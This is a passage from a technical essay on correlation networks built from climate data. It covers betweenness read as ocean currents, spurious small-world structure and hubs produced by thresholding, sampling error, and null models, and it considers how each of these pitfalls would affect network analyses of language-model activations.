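The study repeats the comparison for two fields at once, correlating rainfall at each point in the North Atlantic region with evaporation at each point. SVD of the resulting table of correlations gives pairs of patterns, one for each field, that account for as much of the shared variation as possible. The network version counts how many evaporation points each rainfall point is linked to, and how many rainfall points each evaporation point is linked to. With a threshold of 0.47, which again keeps 1% of the possible links between the fields, both methods pick out the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that steers storms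 towards northern or southern Europe. The match is somewhat weaker than for rainfall alone. The same approach could compare two layers of a language model, with one layer's units as rows and the other's as columns.

Degree counts only direct links, so the stronger case for networks depends on measures that use longer paths. The study tests betweenness and closeness (the inverse of a unit's average distance, in links, from all the others). For rainfall, both correlate less with the first two components than degree does, but their maps still resemble the first component, with the same prominent regions.

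In the rainfall network, degree follows the first principal component, and closeness and betweenness partly follow it too. *How complex climate networks complement eigen techniques* attributes this to the short range of rainfall correlations. Rainfall at one place is only weakly correlated with rainfall a few hundred kilometres away, so the links are placed somewhat randomly. In a random network, units with high degree also tend to lie on many shortest paths.

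### Temperature

Air temperature varies more smoothly across the map than rainfall, and its first two components explain about equal amounts of variance. The degree map resembles the first component less than it did for rainfall, and it resembles the second and third components even less. Closeness partly resembles degree and the first two components. Betweenness looks markedly different from all of these. Its high values form long, thin lines, many of them over the oceans. These lines coincide with large loadings in only a few places, such as the west coasts of North and South America.

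The near-tie between the first two components makes the comparison of degree less informative than it seems. As with the separate blocks, components with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix, so neither map has a fixed form for degree to match. Using both components, the correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$R_{ij} \approx \lambda_1 v_{i1}v_{j1} + \lambda_2 v_{i2}v_{j2}.$$

Each unit can then be drawn as an arrow with coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_{i1}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_{i2}$, and the approximate correlation of two units is the dot product of their arrows. A unit has many links if its arrow is long and many other long arrows point in the same or opposite direction. Degree could therefore follow the first two components together without resembling the map of either one. Comparing degree with the values predicted from both components together would have tested this,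 but the study compares it with one component at a time.

Betweenness has no such simple relation to the loadings. The lines on the temperature map are the study's best example of structure that appears in the network but not in the leading components, though their usefulness depends on what they mean.

### Betweenness as flow

Donges, Zou and colleagues (2010) interpreted the lines as ocean currents in *The backbone of the climate network*. They analysed the same temperature reanalysis and a climate model's simulation of 1860 to 1999, linking grid points by mutual information at a density of 0.5%. They assumed that energy travels through the network along shortest paths, so a point with high betweenness would be a channel for heat. Both maps had lines running between the Arctic and the Antarctic, over the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Some followed known currents, including the Peru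 and Canary currents. Donges and colleagues called the lines a backbone and wrote that PCA could not have found it.

In the simulated data, the rank correlation between betweenness and degree was only 0.25, and points with high betweenness tended to have few links, as a bottleneck would, so the lines were not just chains of hubs. The lines matched currents only partly. The simulated data showed no clear trace of the Gulf Stream or the Kuroshio off Japan. Donges and colleagues attributed this to the model's coarse grid, since these currents are narrow and did appear in higher-resolution data.

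Two statistical tests compared the climate network with random networks. The first used 100 random graphs in which each point had about as many links as before. The second used 100 networks built from artificial time series, generated separately for each grid point. In both tests, the average betweenness map followed degree and contained no backbone. This rules out an explanation based on degree alone, but it is weak evidence that the backbone reflects currents, because both tests remove the correlation between neighbouring places and so cannot show what local correlation would produce by itself. Averaging over 100 networks would also blur any lines that appeared in a different place each time.

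A further check used random-walk betweenness, which follows wandering routes instead of shortest paths, and found no backbone. Donges and colleagues took this as support for their interpretation, arguing that currents carry heat along direct routes while random walks describe diffusion. The result is equally compatible with a backbone that depends on a few accidental links, because such links can redirect many shortest paths but would have less effect on a measure that spreads its weight over many routes.

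**Tests on known flows.** In *Networks from Flows* (2014), Molkenthin, Rehfeld and colleagues tested the interpretation by working in reverse, from a known current to the network it produces. They modelled a fluid that carries heat along (advection) while the heat also spreads out (diffusion). They calculated how a small pulse of heat released at any point would raise the temperature elsewhere, derived the correlation between each pair of points, and linked the 20% of pairs with the strongest correlations.

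They tested three narrow streams running in alternating directions, and two streams that cross. Degree was highest where the water moved fastest. Betweenness was highest at the edges of the streams, where the speed or direction changed, and they write that such regions "outline the flow rather than tracing it". They attribute this to the links inside a fast stream, which run mostly along it, with few across, so a path between the stream and the still water has to go through the zone between them. Lowering the threshold enlarged the well-connected region and pushed the band of high betweenness outwards.

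Molkenthin and colleagues found the same arrangement in a year of daily sea temperatures from the equatorial Pacific. Degree was highest in the fastest current, and betweenness was high where the current's speed changed most sharply from place to place.

*How complex climate networks complement eigen techniques* cites this work and a second paper from the same year to support reading lines of high betweenness as strong currents. This work does connect betweenness with currents, but it contradicts that reading because it finds the lines along the edges of currents. The correction may not apply unchanged to the global maps, because the fluid models kept 20% of possible links and the global networks kept only 0.5% or 1%.

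The second paper, *On the influence of spatial sampling on climate networks* (Molkenthin, Rehfeld and colleagues, 2014), examines how much the results depend on where the nodes are. On a regular grid over a diagonal stream, betweenness was again highest at the stream's edges. When the nodes instead formed two clusters on opposite sides of the stream, degree barely changed, but one of the two bands of high betweenness moved to the middle of the stream, midway between the clusters. That band marked a central region with few nodes rather than a boundary in the flow.

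In another of the paper's models, with a single heat source and random noise at every point, betweenness was high inside the stream, but it had the same shape as degree and so added no information. In daily temperatures from the Asian monsoon region, betweenness showed few clear patterns.

**What a link means.** A deeper objection concerns the individual links. Tupikina, Molkenthin and colleagues (2016), in *Correlation networks from flows. The case of forced and time-dependent advection-diffusion dynamics*, derived the covariance between places in a fluid with random disturbances, allowing the flow to change over time. In simplified notation,

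$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y) = s^2\sum_{l}\sum_{z} G_l(x,z)\,G_l(y,z),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the disturbances and $G_l(x,z)$ is how much of a disturbance that began at place $z$, $l$ time steps ago, is now felt at $x$. A term contributes only if the disturbance has reached both $x$ and $y$. A link therefore means that two places feel disturbances from a common origin, and it does not require anything to travel from one to the other.

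Joining such links into paths makes the problem worse. Places $x$ and $y$ may share disturbances from one origin, while $y$ and $w$ share disturbances from another. The graph then has a path from $x$ to $w$ through $y$, although nothing may pass between $x$ and $w$. Betweenness still counts this path. The same problem arose with units P, Q and S, where Q looked like a bridge but could have been adding up two weakly related inputs.

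Tupikina and colleagues also qualify the finding that degree tracks speed. In their winding stream, the places of high degree did not exactly match the places with strong currents. When disturbances faded quickly, the degree map still reflected the shape of the stream. When disturbances lasted twenty times as long, degree and clustering became almost uniform, although the current was the same.

Shared heating can mislead in a similar way. *Edge anisotropy and the geometric perspective on flow networks* (2016) uses a weighted network and adds up each node's correlations instead of counting its links. This total was high where the current was fast, but it also rose in slow water when an outside source heated a whole patch. To tell the two cases apart, the paper measures the compass direction of each node's links, which requires knowing where each node is. The links tend to line up beside a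 straight, fast current, whereas heating a patch hardly changed the directions of the links inside it.

Betweenness is also the least stable of the measures on real data. Donges and colleagues (2009) ranked grid points by each measure in two networks, one built from Pearson correlation and the other from mutual information. At a density of 1%, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 for closeness, 0.88 for degree adjusted for the area each point represents, and 0.59 for betweenness. A few links can decide a point's betweenness, as they did for D in the seven-unit example, but barely change most other measures.

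Donges and colleagues thought some of the disagreement might be a sign of nonlinear processes in the climate. Haas and colleagues suggest it could be due to chance, because they found similar lines in simulated data with no long-range structure. They also rebuilt the temperature network from newer data on a more even grid. The betweenness maps at densities of 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6% differed noticeably from one another and looked very different from the original backbone. Maps at 8%, 10% and 12% varied less but looked nothing like the sparse ones. Their most recognisable feature was an El Niño-like pattern in the eastern Pacific, and the first rainfall component also describes El Niño.

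Betweenness, the measure that differs most from the leading components, is therefore also the most sensitive to the grid, the threshold and the choice of correlation measure. The fluid models show that betweenness can carry information about a flow, but this does not justify reading a line of high betweenness on a global temperature map as a route that heat takes.

### The two conditions, applied to activations

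*How complex climate networks complement eigen techniques* uses the contrast between rainfall and temperature to suggest, subject to further research, two conditions under which a network is likely to add something. No single component should explain much more variance than the others, and the field should have some spatial coherence, for instance because of winds, currents or links between distant regions. *Complex Network Techniques for Climatological Data Analysis* (Donner, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2017), a later chapter that shares an author with the paper, still presents networks as a complement to EOFs.

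Temperature meets both conditions and rainfall meets neither, so comparing them does not show which condition matters. The temperature series are also more than four times as long as the rainfall series, which makes their correlations more reliable. Testing the conditions separately would require a smooth field with one dominant component and a patchy field without one.

The condition that no single component dominates carries over easily to language models. An analyst can compute the eigenvalues of $R$ for any set of units and see how much larger the first is than the second. The result depends on the chosen text as much as on the model. For example, a mixture of code and prose could create a strong first component that separates the two and disappears when either is analysed alone.

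The condition is a rough guide at best. In the earlier examples, a threshold isolated the tight group of ten units even though one component dominated, and varimax recovered the three separate blocks as well as the graph did even though none dominated. When one component dominates, degree at moderate thresholds should resemble that component, but the graph may or may not contain structure that a careful reading of the other components would miss.

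The second condition, spatial coherence, has no direct counterpart in a language model. Neighbouring grid points have similar weather because air and water connect them, but neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 512 has no special relation to neuron 513. Shuffling the columns of the activation matrix doesn't change the eigenvalues or any unit's degree or betweenness score. Shuffling the grid points on the temperature map wouldn't change these values either, but the lines on the map would break up into scattered dots, and nobody would see a current in them.

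The argument for the backbone depended mostly on the map. Donges and colleagues recognised the lines by comparing them with a chart of ocean currents made from other evidence. A list of neurons with high betweenness has no shape to recognise, and the analyst cannot use the direction of links to distinguish a flow from a shared input, as was possible for the heated patch of water.

In a language model, the layer sequence and the weights might partly replace a map. Within a single token's computation, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the weights show which units can affect which others directly. An analyst could check whether the shortest paths in a correlation network run forward through the layers and along strong weights. But a correlation has no direction, so a shortest path may go up several layers and back down again, and such a path can't be read as a route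 for information. Units in the same layer have no sequence to check against.

The physical argument about links does carry over, and it counts against the flow interpretation. Units that read from the residual stream can correlate because they pick up the same signal, as two places in a fluid can when one disturbance reaches both. What a layer adds to the residual stream tends to stay there unless a later layer cancels it. This loosely resembles the fluid in which disturbances lasted a long time and the degree map no longer showed the shape of the current.

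For rainfall, betweenness added little because spatial coherence made it partly repeat degree. The rank correlation between the two measures is easy to compute for any activation network and doesn't require a map. A high correlation would mean that betweenness mostly reflects the number of links. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because a few unreliable links can also make betweenness differ from degree.

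## Simulations in which the true structure is known

Nobody has an independent record of the climate's true network, so researchers can't check whether a link on the temperature map is correct. In a simulation, they choose the structure, generate data from it, threshold the correlations, and compare the resulting graph with the structure they chose.

Correlation between two units differs from direct coupling, so a thresholded graph of even perfectly measured correlations can look little like the couplings. Correlations estimated from a limited sample also contain errors, which a hard threshold turns into false or missing links. More data reduces only the sampling errors.

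### Random couplings that look organised

Researchers have often described correlation networks as "small-world". A small-world network has much more clustering than a random graph with the same number of links, but paths that are about as short. Donges and colleagues reported this property in their 2009 climate networks and noted the argument that it stabilises the climate and helps information travel through it. The usual summary is the small-world index,

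$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $C$ is the average clustering coefficient, $L$ is the average length of the shortest paths, and $C_{\text{rand}}$ and $L_{\text{rand}}$ are the values for the random graph. An index well above 1 counts as small-world.

Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, tested whether the method alone could produce this result. They simulated 100 units and coupled pairs at random, each with a probability of 0.1. At each of 300 time steps, a unit's value depended on its own previous value, those of the units coupled to it, and random noise. They then thresholded the correlations so that the graph had as many links as there were couplings.

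The clustering coefficient was 0.108 for the couplings and 0.236 for the correlation network. The average path lengths were similar, at 2.16 and 2.31, so the small-world index was 2.04. Anyone who saw only the correlation network would have concluded that the system was small-world.

The cause is that correlation is partly transitive. For any three units,

$$R_{ik}R_{jk} - \sqrt{(1-R_{ik}^2)(1-R_{jk}^2)} \;\le\; R_{ij} \;\le\; R_{ik}R_{jk} + \sqrt{(1-R_{ik}^2)(1-R_{jk}^2)}.$$

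If $R_{ik}$ and $R_{jk}$ are both positive and their squares add up to more than 1, the lower limit is above zero, so $R_{ij}$ must be positive too. If both correlations are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62, and if both are 0.8, it must be at least 0.28. If both are 0.3, the third can be as low as −0.82. But the midpoint of the permitted range is the product $R_{ik}R_{jk}$, which is still positive, so the third correlation tends to be positive. A random graph has no such tendency, because the links from $i$ and $j$ to $k$ do not affect whether $i$ and $j$ are linked to each other.

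The equations of the simulation show where the extra triangles come from. If $A$ is the matrix of coupling strengths, which is symmetric here, the exact covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = (I - A^2)^{-1} = I + A^2 + A^4 + \dots$$

The entry of $A^2$ for units $i$ and $j$ is the sum of $A_{ik}A_{kj}$ over every unit $k$, so two units that share a neighbour covary even if they are not directly coupled (the shared-input effect). For example, a unit coupled to ten others makes all ten correlate with one another. If those correlations pass the threshold, the graph gains 45 links and 120 triangles among units that may have no couplings to each other.

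Hlinka and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 50, 200 and 500 units, several coupling strengths, and densities from below 1% up to 100% for both the couplings and the links. They used the exact covariance matrix, so there was no sampling error. For the great majority of settings, the index was above 1 in all 20 random systems. The highest values were in the hundreds.

Values that high are partly a result of the graphs' sparsity. The clustering coefficient of a random graph is about equal to its link density, so at a density of 1% the clustering ratio alone can reach 100. Many of the sparse graphs were also disconnected, so their average path length covered only pairs of nodes joined by a path. Among connected graphs, the index reached only about 10. That is still a large bias, since the published values that Hlinka and colleagues cite for real systems range from about 1.5 to several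 tens.

The bias was usually weakest when the graph had the same density as the couplings. With 500 units and matching densities of about 3% or less, the index was close to 1. The leading term of the covariance may explain this. In these runs, a direct coupling adds as much to $A^2$ as two shared neighbours do. At a coupling density of 3%, two of the 500 units share 0.45 neighbours on average, so the direct couplings stand out and a strict threshold keeps them. At 10%, they share five on average, and pairs with no direct coupling often have the stronger correlation.

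An analyst can't easily use this, because the true density is usually unknown. Real couplings also vary in strength, so some indirect correlations exceed the weaker direct ones. When Hlinka and colleagues varied the strengths at random, the minimum bias rose.

They suspect that the effect has little to do with time series, because the inequality holds for any correlation matrix. If so, the effect would also occur in a table of activations whose rows are tokens, and we would expect strong clustering among a model's units even if the connections between them were random.

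Bialonski, Horstmann and Lehnertz (2010), in *From brain to earth and climate systems*, found that linking sensors by distance alone can also produce an apparent small world. They recorded the magnetic activity of a resting person's brain with 130 sensors and built a correlation network, which had a clustering coefficient of 0.58 and an average path length of 3.13. They then built a second network without the recordings, using the same number of links to connect the sensors that were closest together. Its clustering coefficient was 0.57 and its average path length was 3.14. Both networks passed the usual test for a small world, although the second contained no information about the brain except where the sensors were.

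They also started from regular square lattices that were too sparse to pass the test because their paths were too long. Replacing fewer than 2% of the links at random made the lattices pass, and in small networks one to five links could be enough. Path length changes this easily because a single long link shortens the route between many pairs of nodes.

Layers have an order, even though the neurons within a layer have no spatial arrangement. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so units in neighbouring layers may correlate more than units in distant layers. A graph that spans many layers could look small-world for that reason alone.

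### Hubs from Gaussian data

Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, took a more abstract approach. They gave each pair of units a random strength and linked the pairs whose strength reached a threshold $t$. The strengths followed

$$X_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\,(Z_i + Z_j) + \sqrt{1-2\rho}\;Y_{ij},$$

where all the $Z$ and $Y$ values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each unit has a general tendency $Z_i$ to form strong pairs, and each pair has its own noise $Y_{ij}$. The parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 0.5, is the correlation between the strengths of two pairs that share a unit. Pairs with no unit in common are independent.

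The thresholded graphs had several features that researchers treat as signs of complexity, although nothing in these data would normally count as complex. A few units had far more links than the rest. Paths were short, and their average length grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of units. The graphs often had orders of magnitude more triangles than a random graph of the same density.

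The hubs appear because a link in a sparse graph requires an extreme value, and a small shift in the average greatly changes the chance of an extreme value. In a network of 100,000 units with 100 links each on average and $\rho = 0.25$, a unit with an average tendency to form links can expect 18, while a unit two standard deviations above average can expect about 790. Cantwell and colleagues warn that such a distribution of link counts could easily be mistaken for a power law, which many network researchers take as evidence of a special growth process.

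Before thresholding, the total strength of each unit's pairs follows a bell curve. The long tail appears only with both the correlation and the threshold. This suggests checking activation networks by comparing each unit's degree with the sum of its correlations. If a few units stand out in degree but not in the sum, the threshold has exaggerated them.

The model did not produce community structure. Its units differ only in their tendency to form links, so no group has more links among its members than those tendencies would produce. The network's clustering coefficient also falls towards zero as the number of units grows. For large $\rho$, the number of triangles per unit keeps growing, but the number of pairs of links that could form two sides of a triangle grows faster.

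This matters for studies that report modules in a language model. Hubs, short paths and many triangles are poor evidence of organisation, since thresholding Gaussian noise with one parameter produces all of them. Modules would be better evidence if thresholding never created them.

But Cantwell and colleagues caution that their model does not apply directly to correlation matrices, because its strengths need not satisfy the inequality above. Three units in the model could have pairwise strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9, which is impossible for correlations. The model therefore leaves out the mechanism that raised clustering in the simulations by Hlinka and colleagues. Ten units with a common neighbour could form a dense group there, which a community algorithm might report as a module. Hlinka and colleagues did not measure modularity, so the two studies do not settle whether thresholding a correlation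 matrix creates modules. They do show that a module can reflect a shared input without any coupling among its members.

### False links from limited data

Finite samples also introduce errors. In *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks*, Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011) generated time series that were independent of one another and thresholded their correlations. The resulting networks looked small-world compared with random graphs.

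The same transitivity affects estimated correlations, because they also obey the inequality. For Gaussian data at a link density of 1%, a rough calculation gives a clustering coefficient of about 4% for independent units measured on 100 independent samples, compared with 1% for a random graph. With 10,000 samples, the coefficient for independent units falls to about 1.2%. This bias shrinks with more data, unlike the bias Hlinka and colleagues found in exact correlations.

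*Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* studies sampling error in a more realistic setting. Haas and colleagues simulated weather as an isotropic Gaussian random field at 5,981 nearly evenly spaced points on a globe. The correlation between two points depended only on the distance between them and fell steadily as that distance grew. The true network links each point to its nearest neighbours, so it has no hubs, special routes or long links. In most experiments, they drew 100 independent samples and built a network from the estimated correlations.

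An estimated correlation scatters around its true value. If the scatter is roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, the chance that a pair with true correlation $R_{ij}$ gets a link is

$$P(\text{link}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{R_{ij}-\tau}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a pair with no true correlation and 100 samples, $s$ is about 0.1. At a cut-off of 0.3 the chance of a false link is then only about one in a thousand, but the globe has 17.9 million pairs, so thousands of false links are almost certain.

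The height of the cut-off matters a lot in one version of the field, where correlations fall off as $e^{-d/0.1}$, with the distance $d$ in radians. About 0.65% of pairs therefore have a true correlation above 0.2, but the simulated networks with that cut-off contained 3.1% of all possible links, so around four in five of their links were false. At a cut-off of 0.5, the true share is about 0.12% and the simulated networks contained about 0.1% of all possible links.

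Raising the threshold removes false links, but it also leaves fewer routes between regions, so each remaining false link has more effect on betweenness. On a regular latitude and longitude grid with a link density of 0.5%, the highest betweenness was 0.0017 in the true network and about 0.024 in the estimated networks, fourteen times as high. The lines of high betweenness moved from one simulation to the next because they followed the false links. Haas and colleagues still found such lines with 500 samples.

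False links lowered the clustering coefficient in these simulations. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Hlinka and colleagues compared correlation networks with random graphs, which have very little clustering. The true network on the globe is like a lattice and has a lot of clustering, which false links reduce by joining distant regions whose other points have no links to each other. The estimated clustering coefficient can therefore be lower than that of the true correlation network and still be much higher than a random graph's.

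False links on the globe look real because they tend to occur in bundles, with many points in one region linked to many points in another. This makes them harder to dismiss than scattered false links would be.

Suppose neighbouring points $x$ and $x'$ have a correlation of 0.9, and neither has any true correlation with a distant point $y$. If $x$ and $y$ happen to correlate in the data, $x'$ and $y$ probably will too, because $x$ and $x'$ have nearly the same values. The errors in the two estimated correlations with $y$ also correlate at about 0.9. With 100 samples and a cut-off of 0.3, the chance of a false link between $x'$ and $y$ is normally about 0.1%, but it rises to about 63% when the estimated correlation between $x$ and $y$ is 0.35.

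Climate researchers had treated a long link as real if it belonged to a bundle, because they thought only isolated links could arise by chance. Haas and colleagues show that this test fails when neighbouring points correlate strongly. Bundles were more common in real climate data than in the simulations, so some of those in the climate data are probably genuine.

Language models could have the same problem. Neurons or heads with nearly identical activations would share sampling errors, so one chance correlation could produce dozens of links to another group. The graph would appear to show a robust connection between two modules, because the connection would remain after any single unit was removed and perhaps after a modest change in the threshold.

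**False hubs.** Some units get more false links than others. Haas and colleagues made half the points change slowly, with a correlation of 0.7 between one time step and the next, compared with 0.2 for the other half. This barely changed the true correlations between points, but the slow points had more links in the estimated networks.

Slow series contain less independent information. If two unrelated series have correlations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between successive steps, the variance of their estimated correlation grows by a factor of

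$$1 + \frac{2\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha\beta}.$$

For two slow points this factor is 2.9, so 100 samples are equivalent to about 34 independent ones. If both values are 0.9, the factor is 9.5, and 40 years of monthly data are equivalent to about 50 independent months. Most pairs on the globe have true correlations near zero, so noisier estimates move more pairs above the threshold than below it.

Extra data did not remove this bias in networks with a fixed link density. The slow points still had more links with 500 samples, because the bias depends on how noisy their estimates are relative to those of the other points. In real temperature data, the points with the most links also tend to be those where temperature changes most slowly.

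Text also has slow and fast variables. A unit that tracks the language or subject of a document may stay at a similar level for hundreds of tokens, while a unit that responds to commas changes constantly. The same text therefore gives far fewer effectively independent samples of the slow unit. That unit could become a hub through sampling error, and a researcher might well accept the result because a unit that tracks the subject seems a plausible hub.

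When Haas and colleagues transformed the field so that a few values were very large, as in rainfall data, the Pearson correlation produced many false long links, even with 1,000 samples. One event that happens to occur in two places at once can dominate the estimate. Using ranks instead of the values themselves avoided the false long links. Coincidences between rare features are a related problem.

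Sampling error also affects PCA, and Haas and colleagues say that scarce data causes analogous problems for principal components of climate data. For 5,981 independent units and 100 samples, random matrix theory gives a largest sample eigenvalue of about 76, although every true eigenvalue is 1. But one badly estimated correlation hardly affects a leading component, which depends on the whole correlation matrix, whereas one false link in a network can change betweenness across the graph.

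### What a hard cut-off discards

A thresholded graph also loses information that was in the correlations, however well the analyst measured them.

**Sign.** Suppose two groups of ten units correlate at 0.6 within each group and at −0.6 between them. Thresholding the absolute values gives a single block of 20 linked units. Setting negative correlations to zero gives two separate blocks, as two unrelated groups would. The first principal component explains 62% of the variance and separates the groups by giving them loadings of opposite sign, which also shows that they are negatively correlated.

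A hard cut-off makes strong and marginal links identical and discards evidence about which links to trust. In the simulations by Haas and colleagues, false links were usually just above the threshold. Weighting links by strength reduced the number of long false bundles by several orders of magnitude in some settings. With 500 samples, these bundles disappeared from the weighted networks but were as common as before in the unweighted ones.

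Masuda and colleagues describe two sets of three units. In each set, one unit interacts directly with the other two, which are correlated only indirectly. The direct correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 in the first set, and the indirect one is 0.4. In the second set, the direct correlations are 0.3 and 0.4, and the indirect one is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps only the direct links in the first set but deletes every link in the second. No single cut-off works for both sets, because it would have to be above 0.4 to exclude the indirect link in the first and no higher than 0.3 to keep both direct links in the second.

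A small correlation can also be well established. With 49,000 independent samples, a correlation of 0.05 is about 11 standard errors from zero, but a cut-off of 0.3 still removes it because the cut-off applies only to the correlation's size.

A stricter threshold can remove true links while keeping false ones, as happened in *Quantum Generative Modeling of Single-Cell transcriptomes*, a 2025 study of simulated gene activity. The simulation contained a chain of three known links between four genes. Pearson correlation recovered them at cut-offs up to 0.4. At higher cut-offs the true links disappeared first, and a larger proportion of the false ones remained. Some genes were active most of the time, so they were often active together by chance, and this produced stronger correlations than the real interactions did.

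Thresholding works well when most of the true values are zero. *Sparse Covariance Neural Networks* (2024) reports a test in which only 5% or 20% of the entries in the true covariance matrix differed from zero. As the number of samples grew, deterministic thresholding identified those entries perfectly. The result depends on a clear gap between the zeros and the other values. On the simulated globe, correlations fall smoothly with distance, so no cut-off is more natural than another. Attention heads that all read from the residual stream may resemble the globe more than the sparse matrix, though an analyst can check the distribution of correlations for a gap.

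### Comparing two networks

Many questions about language models involve comparing two graphs, such as graphs built from code and from prose, or from two training checkpoints. The analyst has to decide whether to give both graphs the same cut-off (an absolute threshold) or the same link density (a proportional threshold).

If the same absolute threshold is applied to two sets of correlations, the stronger set produces a graph with more links. A denser graph generally has shorter paths and more clustering, so a difference in overall correlation can look like a difference in organisation. Masuda and colleagues give the example of brain studies that find less small-world structure in patients than in healthy people, which might only reflect weaker correlations in the patients.

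A proportional threshold gives both graphs the same density, but the graph with weaker correlations then includes weaker links, and more of those are likely to be false. It also prevents the analyst from reporting a difference in density, even though a change in overall correlation may be the main difference between the two conditions.

An invented example shows both biases. One hundred units form the same ten groups of ten in two conditions, giving 450 within-group pairs. Units in different groups are uncorrelated, and the correlation within groups is 0.5 in the first condition and 0.25 in the second. The table shows roughly what a researcher would get from 100 independent samples of each condition.

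| Threshold | Correlation of 0.5 within groups | Correlation of 0.25 within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 0.4 | 400 true links, almost none false | 20 true links, almost none false |
| Proportional, the strongest 450 pairs | 445 true links, 5 false | 325 true links, 125 false |

With the absolute threshold, the groups seem to vanish in the second condition. With the proportional threshold they remain, but more than a quarter of the links are false, so the groups look less separate than in the first condition. The second condition therefore looks less modular with either threshold, although only the strength of the correlations changed.

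With enough data, the proportional threshold would give the correct result, because all the pairs inside groups would rank above the rest. The absolute threshold would do worse, because every correlation of 0.25 would then be estimated as below 0.4. If five of the ten groups had dissolved, the proportional threshold would fail at any sample size, because it would still keep 450 links when only 225 pairs were correlated.

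Unequal sequence lengths can also distort comparisons between graphs. Zheng and colleagues build one matrix per sequence, and the estimates from the shortest sequences (256 tokens) have about twice the standard error of those from the longest (1,024 tokens), even before allowing for the similarity of neighbouring tokens. At the same link density, a graph from a short sequence will therefore tend to contain more false links, and its clustering, paths and hubs may differ from those of a longer sequence even if the model handled both in the same way.

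## Null models and alternatives to a hard threshold

Maximising modularity finds communities even in random graphs, so an analyst who finds modules in an activation network needs to know what score the same search would reach on a network without modules. That score depends on the null model, and the null model that network researchers use most often is wrong for correlations.

### Random graphs can look modular

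In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) studied graphs in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. In one example, 200 nodes have about 400 links between them. A random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that at least one typically puts about 36 links inside each group. That division has a modularity of about 0.5, higher than the 0.37 of the seven-unit graph with two genuine triangles.

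For $N$ nodes and a link probability $p$, Guimerà and colleagues approximate the highest modularity as

$$Q \approx \left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pN}\right)^{2/3}.$$

A random graph of 1,000 units with a link density of 1% would have a modularity of about 0.32. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) prove in *Modularity and random graphs* that modularity falls as one over the square root of the average degree, somewhat more slowly than this formula implies for dense graphs.

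McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing an algorithm's division of a graph with a random division of the same graph. Random divisions have an expected modularity below zero, so almost any optimised division will score higher. A fair test is to run the same algorithm on newly generated random graphs.

The modularity score is much more stable than the communities that produce it. McDiarmid and Skerman report a bound that implies removing 1% of the links changes the highest possible score by less than 0.02. But whether a single link is present between two clusters can determine whether the highest-scoring division merges or separates them. So similar modularity scores on two samples of text are weak evidence that the model has the same modules in both.

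### Why fixed degrees are the wrong constraint

The configuration model, the usual null model for modularity, preserves each node's degree but otherwise treats links as independent. Links in a correlation network are not independent, because correlation is partly transitive. Masuda and colleagues point out that randomising the links destroys the triangles that transitivity produces, so even a network built from noise looks unusually clustered by comparison.

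Using correlations as link weights does not solve the problem. MacMahon and Garlaschelli consider 1,000 time series in eight groups of 4 to 502, with perfect correlation inside groups and none between them. The configuration model predicts a correlation of 0.75 inside the largest group, and 0.37 between that group and the next largest. That leaves only 0.25 of the largest group's internal correlation as evidence of a community, compared with nearly all of it for the smallest group, so the largest group is paradoxically hard to detect.

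*Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks* (2025) acknowledges a similar conflict. Its theory assumes that link weights are independent once the communities are known, but correlations computed from one table of data depend on each other even then.

One remedy is to randomise the correlation matrix before building the graph. The Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer algorithm generates random covariance matrices whose off-diagonal entries have, in expectation, the same mean and variance as those of the real matrix. It computes these matrices from artificial random samples, so they have the transitivity of genuine covariances.

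*Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* (2013) compared the H–Q–S null with degree-preserving randomisation, using networks of correlated brain anatomy. Clustering looked stronger relative to the degree-preserving null, because that null had lost the transitive structure. But the suitability of a null model depends on the measure. According to the paper, H–Q–S networks are less suitable for judging path lengths because they do not reproduce the original degrees.

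A variant that Masuda and colleagues call the correlation matrix configuration model preserves, on average, each unit's variance and the sum of its covariances with the other units. It is the closest equivalent of fixing the node degrees in a network, and it still produces valid covariance matrices.

### Randomising the activations

Another approach is to randomise the activation matrix itself and repeat the analysis. The simplest version shuffles each unit's column independently, which keeps the unit's values but removes its relation to the other units. The result shows how many links and triangles the method creates from unrelated units.

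Shuffling assumes that the order of the rows doesn't matter. In text it does, because slowly changing units gain extra false links. Shuffling removes the slow changes, so the null data contain too few false links.

Phase randomisation preserves the correlation between a unit's values at nearby tokens. It treats each unit's column of activations as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave, gives it a random starting point, and adds the waves together again. The new values tend to be roughly Gaussian, so a unit that was zero on most tokens no longer is, which makes the method a poor choice for sparse features.

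Rotation avoids that problem. It joins the ends of each column into a ring and turns each ring by a different random amount, which preserves the values and their order. For text, an analyst could instead permute whole sequences, in a different order for each unit. If the sequences all have the same length, this also preserves any effect of a token's position.

Two units may correlate because of position alone, if both become more active as a sequence gets longer. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) warns that a correlation can pass a test against slowly varying noise and still be spurious if both series are simple trends.

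Most of these procedures remove all correlation between units. A difference between the real and randomised data therefore shows only that the units are not independent, and a single signal common to all of them would be enough to cause it. Evidence for modules requires a null model that includes this common signal.

### Removing noise and the common signal

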